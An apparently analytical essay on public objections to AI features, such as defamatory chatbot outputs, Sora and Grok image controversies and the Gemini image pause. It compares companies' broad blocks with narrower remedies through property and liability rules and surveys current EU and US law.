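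In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI never explained why each name was blocked. It said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored that name within days.

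**Gemma.** In October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that its AI model Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. She told the company to shut the model down until Google could control it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, and said it had never intended the model to answer factual questions from the public. Developers could still use Gemma through their own software, and anyone who had downloaded a copy could still ask it about Blackburn.

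### The episodes compared

| Episode | Who objected, and to what | Opt-out offered first? | Change for everyone | What other users lost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Review, 2026 | Writers, to the unauthorized use of their names | Yes, by email | Superhuman disabled it | Advice under famous names | Superhuman planned a version with experts' consent |
| Sora characters, 2025 | Studios, to copying | Yes, one work at a time | Block on well-known characters | Fan videos, including harmless ones | Disney agreed to a license, but the app closed |
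| King in Sora, 2025 | His estate, to degrading videos | Only for the "recently deceased" | Block on videos of King | Respectful and satirical videos of him | OpenAI called it a pause, and the app closed six months later |
| Google Photos, 2015 | A user, to a racist label | No | No results for gorillas | Searches for their own pictures | At least eight years |
| Sky, 2024 | Johansson, to a voice like hers | No | OpenAI withdrew the voice | One voice of five | OpenAI left Sky out of the new voices it added that September |
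| Gemini images, 2024 | Users of X, to false history | No | Google paused all images of people | Every picture of a person | About six months |
| Names in ChatGPT, by 2024 | Hood and Turley, to false claims | No, the block was the remedy | ChatGPT stopped at the name | Answers about anyone with that name | OpenAI restored one name within days |
| Gemma, 2025 | A senator, to a false accusation | No | Google removed it from one website | An easy way to try the model | Developers never lost access |

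The opt-outs for Expert Review and for Sora's characters both left the work of opting out to people who had never asked to be in the product. Sora had its opt-out at launch, while Superhuman added one to Expert Review only after writers complained. Both companies changed course within days of offering the opt-out. In most of the other episodes, a personal setting for users would have been irrelevant.

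The Gemini case comes closest to an exception. A setting that turned off the variety Gemini added would have satisfied a user who wanted an accurate picture of German soldiers, but people who objected to what the pictures implied about history, or about white people, wanted a different default. Neither group needed Google to stop generating unrelated pictures of people, such as nurses.

### Why companies block too much

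A company and its users don't bear the same costs. Suppose a feature earns a company $50,000 a year and is worth $500,000 a year to its users. One person objects to a small part of it, and a precise fix would cost $200,000 a year. If the company pays for the fix, it loses $150,000 a year, so it removes the feature. The objector is equally safe either way, but the users lose $500,000, and everyone together is $350,000 worse off than with the fix. (These figures are invented.)

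Removing a feature is also faster than repairing it. A company can switch it off the same afternoon a newspaper calls about an offensive picture, whereas engineers might need months to fix it. That speed makes a temporary block easy to defend, but it explains little about why Google Photos still left out gorillas after eight years.

Some narrower fixes were harder than they look. Google could have kept the gorilla label and shown it only when the software was almost certain. Suppose people upload a billion photos of Black users, and the stricter software mislabels one in ten million. That would still put the insulting label on 100 photos. A second program could block the label whenever it detected a human face. If it missed only 1% of faces, and the two programs made unrelated mistakes, one mislabeled photo would remain. But when the first program mislabels a dark, blurry photo, the second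 will probably miss the face too. Google therefore had reason to be cautious, and customers' trouble finding safari pictures was unlikely to cause a scandal.

ChatGPT's name filter was both too broad and too narrow. If 300 other people shared the name of a man ChatGPT had defamed, the filter blocked answers about all 301. A user could still ask about "the Australian mayor in the bribery scandal" and might get the same false story. The ideal fix would have corrected only the false claim. When the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, it said OpenAI had told the complainant that it couldn't correct the date and could only block all information about him.

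Superhuman could easily have made a narrower fix to Expert Review by deleting the names and keeping the comments, since the advice didn't depend on whose name was on it. It may not have wanted to, because names like Stephen King's were most of what it was selling. Removing the Sky voice was fairly narrow, since four other voices remained, and so was the block on Martin Luther King Jr., which didn't affect the rest of Sora. The widest block was Google's pause on pictures of people, and Google had identified the cause within a day.

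### What gave the objectors leverage

In the exit-voice-loyalty game, a provider listens to a user because she could leave. Losing Angwin or the King estate as a customer would not have hurt the providers, so both needed another way to put pressure on them.

Angwin had the law. New York requires written consent before a company uses a living person's name for advertising or trade, and California has a similar rule. Such claims are often too small to pursue alone. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750, which wouldn't interest many lawyers, but 500 writers with the same claim would be owed at least $375,000. Angwin makes this argument for a class action in her complaint. (The $5 million that several outlets mentioned isn't an estimate of the damages. It is the threshold a class action like hers has to exceed to be heard in federal court.)

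The studios had copyright law and characters that OpenAI wanted to license. King's estate was in a weaker legal position. In California, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, but the rules vary by state and may not cover deepfakes. The law professor Kristelia García told NPR, in *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*, that a company might therefore see "little legal downside" in waiting for someone to complain. But few companies would want a public dispute with King's daughter over videos of him making monkey noises.

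Johansson had fame and lawyers, and Blackburn sat on a Senate committee that questions technology companies. Alciné had only a screenshot, but it was so plainly humiliating for Google that he needed nothing else. An ordinary person with a subtler complaint would have had much less leverage. The woman who sued xAI as Jane Doe says X refused her request to take down Grok's altered picture of her.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% in a day, four days after Google paused the Gemini images. The drop therefore can't have caused the pause, though it may have made Google more careful about ending it. Investors probably mattered more in the case of ChatGPT's adult mode, where The Next Web thinks their objection may have been decisive.

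None of these objectors had a veto. Superhuman could have stopped after offering Angwin an email address. OpenAI withdrew Sky while denying that it had done anything wrong, and Google ignored most of Blackburn's demand. If Angwin wins, a judge could order Superhuman not to use people's names without consent. Unlike an apology, that order would be binding. But the power would belong to the court rather than to Angwin, and Superhuman could still bring back Expert Review with experts who had agreed to it.

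### Objections that failed

These eight episodes make objecting look more effective than it is, because journalists are more likely to write about successes. Suppose people make 1,000 serious objections to AI products and 50 succeed. If the press covered 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures, readers would hear about 40 successes and 19 failures. They would conclude that about two in three objections succeed, when only one in 20 does.

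Failed objections are easy to find. In November 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora altogether because of the danger from deepfakes. This was far more than King's estate or the studios had asked for, and OpenAI kept the app running until closing it for its own reasons.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, had a complaint much like Brian Hood's. In 2023, ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him in 2025. It did so partly because the journalist hadn't believed the story, which meant Walters had suffered no measurable harm. Hood never sued, but his name ended up on ChatGPT's blocked list. OpenAI may have worried more about him because his complaint was one of the first of its kind and he had been a whistleblower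 in the case that ChatGPT got wrong. The outcome may also have depended on who happened to read his lawyers' letter.

Other objectors got part of what they wanted. When users posted many imitations of Studio Ghibli's cartoons online in March 2025, critics complained that OpenAI was exploiting the studio's work. OpenAI blocked requests for the style of a living artist but still allowed the styles of studios. Jackson notes that OpenAI used the Ghibli style in its demonstration of Sora 2 six months later.

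Users who object to a block usually do worst. The #Keep4o campaigners got their model back for only six months. The Sora users who had lost their favorite characters could not point to a law entitling them to a SpongeBob video, and most of them were using a free app. A studio that loses control of a character can show a court that it owns the character, but a user who can no longer make a ten-second joke has lost very little and has little reason to hire a lawyer, however many other users are affected.

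## What remedies lie between a personal setting and a general ban?

When companies gave in to an objector, they often removed a whole feature when a narrower change would have protected the objector just as well. Courts and legislatures have long dealt with similar conflicts over pollution. A factory's neighbors can't opt out of its smoke, but few cities want to close every factory. The law can instead require the factory to get the neighbors' consent or pay them for the damage, and either approach could apply to AI.

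### Three ways to protect an interest

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) separate two decisions. The state first decides whose interest wins, for example one man's in making noise or his neighbor's in having quiet. It then decides how to protect that interest.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants what someone else owns must get the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can go ahead without consent if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. An inalienable right, such as the right not to be a slave, is one that its holder can't sell even if she wants to. Most interests get a mixture of these protections. For example, a buyer needs a homeowner's consent, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays her, and a sale she makes while drunk may not count.

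Consent works badly when many people have to agree. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay $100, or $10 million in total, to turn 1,000 parcels of land into a park. The owners value their land at $8,000 per parcel, or $8 million in total, so everyone could gain from a sale. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 per parcel, hoping for a bigger share of the $2 million difference, the town can't afford the park. The government can avoid this by setting the price itself, but it may then underpay an owner who is deeply attached to her land, because it can't tell whether she is sincere or bargaining.

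*Optional Law in Property* reports that many later writers reject Calabresi and Melamed's view that property rules are more efficient than liability rules when bargaining is cheap.

### One feature under different rules

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI feature benefits each of 1,000 users by 10 and harms each of 20 other people by 200. The users gain 10,000 and the other 20 people lose 4,000, for a net gain of 6,000.

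Under a property rule, the company needs all 20 to agree. If each accepts 300, the company pays 6,000 out of the users' gains and everyone is better off. But if 19 of them settle for 200 each, the last can demand nearly 6,200. She in effect has a collective veto, because all 1,000 users lose the feature if she overestimates what the company will pay or won't agree at any price.

Under a liability rule, the company compensates each of the 20 people for her loss of 200 and keeps the feature running. It could cover the cost by charging each user 4. This works only if the official estimate of the loss is about right. If each person actually loses 600, the total harm of 12,000 exceeds the feature's benefit, but a company that owes each person only 200 will keep it running.

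A subject-level block leaves the 20 out of the feature. Suppose this lowers its value to each user from 10 to 9.5:

| Rule | Users and company | The 20 people | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10,000 | −4,000 | 6,000 |
| Property rule, and one person refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liability rule, with full compensation | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Subject-level block for all 20 | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |

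The block prevents the harm instead of paying for it, so it does better than compensation as long as each user loses less than 4 from it.

The block is a property rule that applies to one person at a time. Each of the 20 can still refuse, but her refusal removes only her. If all 20 matter equally to the feature, including her is worth 25 to all the users combined, far less than the 200 she would lose, so she would gain nothing by holding out. One person can therefore stop the whole feature only if the company can't leave her out. The company can leave Paula out because an image generator works almost as well without her, whereas a single house left in the middle of a park might spoil the park.

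Sometimes a company can't exempt the people a feature will harm because nobody knows in advance who they are. Suppose criminals use a voice-cloning tool to defraud 20 people a year. The company can't ask those 20 for consent or put them on an opt-out list, but it could compensate them afterward. Calabresi and Melamed make the same argument about car accidents, where a driver can't negotiate beforehand with everyone he might hit.

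Calabresi and Melamed also describe a less familiar rule, under which the neighbors can stop a factory's pollution but have to pay for its losses. The 20 people in the example wouldn't pay 10,000 to avoid a loss of 4,000. If 60 people each stood to lose 200, they could avoid a total loss of 12,000 by paying 10,000, or about 167 each, but each might hope that the others would pay. Calabresi and Melamed think the rule could be fair when a factory employs poor workers and its smoke drifts over a rich neighborhood. But the same rule would charge a woman for stopping other people from undressing her in a photograph, which would be grotesque.

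### Why money is a poor answer to sexualized images

If a liability rule covered sexualized images, a man could have an AI system undress Paula whenever he was willing to pay the official price, and she couldn't refuse. In general, a liability rule lets people "compel transfers to themselves and pay damages" (*Rethinking Legal Rights*, 1986).

Calabresi and Melamed ask why a thief shouldn't just pay for what he took. They reply that an official price only approximates what a thing is worth to its owner, so the thief's willingness to pay it doesn't show that he values the thing more than the owner does. They think this applies even more strongly to the body, and that no state would presume to weigh the harm of a rape to the victim against its benefit to the rapist. An altered photograph raises the same difficulty, though it is not a rape. Most women wouldn't sell permission for such a picture,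 so a court has no sale from which to work out a price.

The thief also differs from the driver because he knows whom he will harm and could have asked for permission. The same is true of a man who uploads a particular woman's photograph, so the reason for using a liability rule in the voice-cloning example doesn't apply to him.

Damages also deter people poorly if few victims can collect them. If a court would award $20,000 but only one victim in 100 can identify the user and afford to sue him, making the picture costs him $200 on average. Calabresi and Melamed argue that even a thief who is certain to be caught should pay more than the value of what he stole, because otherwise anyone could turn another person's right to refuse into a mere right to payment. A victim may still need money for lost work or therapy, so it makes sense to compensate her as well as prohibit the picture.

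### What a total can hide

Without any protection, the feature in the example still produces a total of 6,000, even though 20 people lose 200 each. The total would be the same if 4,000 people each lost 1, a loss most of them might never notice. The feature passes Calabresi and Melamed's test of efficiency if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them anything.

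The losers may also be mostly from one group. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims. If all 20 people who lose in the example are women, and half of the users are women, the average man gains 10 and the average woman gains about 1.9. The average for women hides the difference between the 500 who gain 10 each and the 20 who lose 200 each.

Money can make this worse, because what people will pay or accept depends partly on how rich they are. If a court bases damages on lost earnings, a film star will get more than a student for the same kind of picture. A company that had to pay those damages would have more reason to protect the film star than the student.

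### What existing law lets people do

These were the main legal remedies in the EU and the United States in December 2026:

| Law | Who can use it | What it stops | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 21 | A person whose data an organization uses | That use of her data, unless the organization has overriding reasons | Her |
| GDPR Article 22 | A person facing a fully automated decision with serious effects | A decision without human involvement, with exceptions | Her |
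| California's rules on automated decisions (from January 2027) | A resident facing a significant decision | Use of the technology in her case, with exceptions | Her |
| Take It Down Act | The person in an intimate picture, or her representative | Display of that picture on one platform | Her, from everyone who uses that platform |
| EU ban on intimate deepfakes | Anyone who complains or sues, and the authorities | AI systems that make such pictures without consent | People whom users of those systems might depict |

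These remedies all resemble a property rule more than a liability rule, because a company can't override a person's refusal just by paying her a fixed price. But several let the company override it for particular reasons, which a strict property rule would not allow.

### Objecting to the use of data and to automated decisions

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, come closest to an individual opt-out. One of them, Article 21, lets a person object when an organization relies on its own "legitimate interests" or on a public task to justify using their data. The objection must rest on grounds that relate to the person's situation, and the organization has to stop unless it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the person's or needs the data for a legal claim. If the person objects to direct marketing, the organization always has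 to stop using the data for that purpose.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right to refuse a fully automated decision unless it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

The EU may change how the GDPR treats AI. On October 21, 2026, the national governments agreed on a position that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) relays a less favorable account by the privacy group noyb, which says the text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Companies therefore wouldn't need consent, even from people who had never been their customers. The text mentions the right to object,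 but critics say people already have it. A person who doesn't know that an AI company has her old posts is also unlikely to object.

The proposal isn't law, so people still have their existing rights. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until its members agree on their own position.

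California's privacy agency adopted a similar right in 2025 but gave businesses until January 1, 2027, to comply. The right covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result, so a Californian may be able to contest an automated decision only after it is made. Further exceptions apply to some hiring and admissions decisions.

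### Removing a picture on request

The US Take It Down Act gives a person more power than an opt-out does, because her request can remove a picture for everyone who uses a platform. The act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish real or AI-generated intimate pictures of someone without her consent. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies (Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*). If a platform misses the deadline, the person can report it to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this duty (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

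She first has to know that the picture exists. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) points out that she may be unable to find out without uploading her own photo to a search tool. A picture can also spread online in 48 hours. More than a hundred people allegedly saw Jane Doe's altered picture in three days. The request also doesn't change the AI system, so a user can make and post a new picture, which she then has to find too.

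The Take It Down Act might not have covered many of Grok's bikini pictures. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) says an ordinary swimsuit photo probably wouldn't meet the law's definition of an intimate picture.

It's also unclear what makes a request valid. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* describes two readings. Under the first, a platform must act once the request includes all the required information. Under the second, the picture must also be what the requester says it is. The first reading helps victims quickly, but someone could abuse it to remove a lawful picture. The second guards against that abuse but requires even a small forum to settle difficult questions in two days.

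### The EU ban on intimate deepfakes

The EU ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, applies before anyone posts a picture. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids companies from providing an AI system intended to make realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions.

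An adult can consent, so this part of the ban works like a property rule. The same law bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and nobody can consent to that on a child's behalf. This is close to inalienability, although the police can produce such material for an investigation where national law allows it, and companies can test their safeguards.

The European Commission says in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that individuals and organizations can complain to the authorities or go to court. A women's group could therefore act without waiting for a victim to come forward, much as Smuha recommended. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

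The ban has some large gaps. It doesn't cover pictures that show a person partly nude without revealing her intimate parts. The Grok scandal, which prompted the law, included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The ban probably still doesn't cover such pictures, or pictures that only remove a woman's hijab. The ban on using these systems applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a picture presumably doesn't violate this rule, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

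The requirement to take reasonable precautions is a compromise. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a nonprofit that studies automated systems, warned that a ban could go too far, particularly for open-source AI, and argued that developers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else gets around them. The final text largely reflects this view, so a woman may still be harmed even when the company has obeyed the law.

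UA.News, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act. The first day is too early to conclude that the ban has failed, but the count shows that these sites didn't close voluntarily. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such tools off their services.

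### Asking everyone affected first

*AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) proposes a far more general form of consent. It starts from the ideal that no AI system should affect anyone, user or not, who hasn't explicitly approved it.

A company or other operator would write an alignment statement that explains the system's purpose, data, energy consumption and expected effects on different people. Those people would then decide whether to approve the system. An approval statement would record who had agreed, for how long, and what would happen if the system behaved differently than the operator had promised. The operator would pay participants for the effort of understanding the system. Anyone could complain if a system affected her in a way she hadn't approved.

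In their example, a high school teacher wants to use a language model to write quizzes, grade essays and help students look things up. Parents and school administrators have to approve. The administrators might insist that the model avoid humanlike language, and parents might ask about its environmental impact. If the information they get turns out to be wrong, the teacher stops using the model and can complain to the company that supplied it, so responsibility passes up the chain to whoever made the mistake.

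Requiring everyone's approval could work reasonably well in one classroom, but it gets harder as the group grows. Suppose each person has an independent 99% chance of approving. The chance of unanimous approval is about 78% for 25 families and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people. A system like ChatGPT affects many millions of people, so this requirement would stop it from launching.

Hodel and Kotut suggest evaluating a use of AI by its approval score, the share of affected people who approve. This doesn't require unanimity, but it again lets a large majority outweigh the few who are harmed. If all 1,000 users in the earlier example approved and the 20 people who bore the harm refused, the score would be 98%.

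The operator would also have to know in advance whom the system will affect. A teacher has a list of students, but xAI could not have known in 2025 that someone would alter Doe's photograph. People would also have to read a statement for each system that affects them. If each statement took 15 minutes to read and 100 systems affected a person each year, she would spend 25 hours reading them. Many people would probably approve without reading.

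The rules for complaints are also hard to reconcile with the rules for approval. Hodel and Kotut write that a political or aesthetic disagreement may not justify a complaint, but that a language model's systematic neglect of indigenous knowledge would. Yet they also imagine parents who refuse approval because of a model's political values. If their children's teacher used the model anyway, those parents could complain that it affected their children without approval, so a political disagreement would justify a complaint. The teacher could satisfy them by adding a second model with different values. That might work for looking things up, but if the two models graded essays, the same essay could get different grades.

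Hodel and Kotut acknowledge that their ideal is "practically infeasible" and present it as a way to rethink regulation. Their complaint process seems the most usable part, since it doesn't require an operator to identify everyone affected beforehand. But a person would still have to show that the system had affected her, which is difficult if she doesn't know that an employer or a bank used it.

### Regional blocks, consent registers and human alternatives

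Other remedies are easier to introduce, but each leaves some people unprotected:

| Remedy | What it does | Who or what remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Regional block | Stops a behavior for users in one place | People there, from users elsewhere |
| Consent register | Lets companies check who has agreed or refused | People who aren't on a list of refusals, and anyone whom a company doesn't check |
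| Mandatory alternative to AI | Gives a person another way to get a service or decision | People harmed by someone else's use of AI |

A regional block, such as those several countries imposed on Grok, applies only where the government has authority, and it must also survive any court challenge. After Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, says people should shun such apps but considers the law far too broad. If a court also finds it too broad, Minnesotans could lose even the protection that a narrower law would have given them.

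A consent register can list people who refuse or people who agree. If it lists refusals, Paula has to know it exists and sign up. If it lists people who agree, she is protected by default, but a user can't put his grandmother in a birthday picture until she has registered. Under the EU ban, distributors of AI systems intended to make intimate pictures of real people need something similar, a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

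Checking a large register also produces mistakes. Suppose 100,000 people have refused, and the software compares each uploaded face with all of theirs. Even if it wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons, it would block nearly one in ten faces of people who had not refused. A stricter standard for matches would reduce these errors but miss more of the people who had refused. People would also have to give up some privacy to join, because the register would store their faces.

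A law could require an alternative to AI, such as a human loan officer or a doctor who doesn't use it. This protects a person from an AI system's decision about her, but not from altered photographs or from competition with applicants who use AI. The alternative may also be worse than the AI service. Suppose a bank spends $200,000 a year on a team that reviews applications without AI. Each review costs $20 if 10,000 people use the team but $2,000 if only 100 do, which gives the bank a strong incentive to cut the team and make applicants wait. The law would therefore also need to limit the wait and the fee, or an applicant who needed the money soon would have to accept the software's decision.
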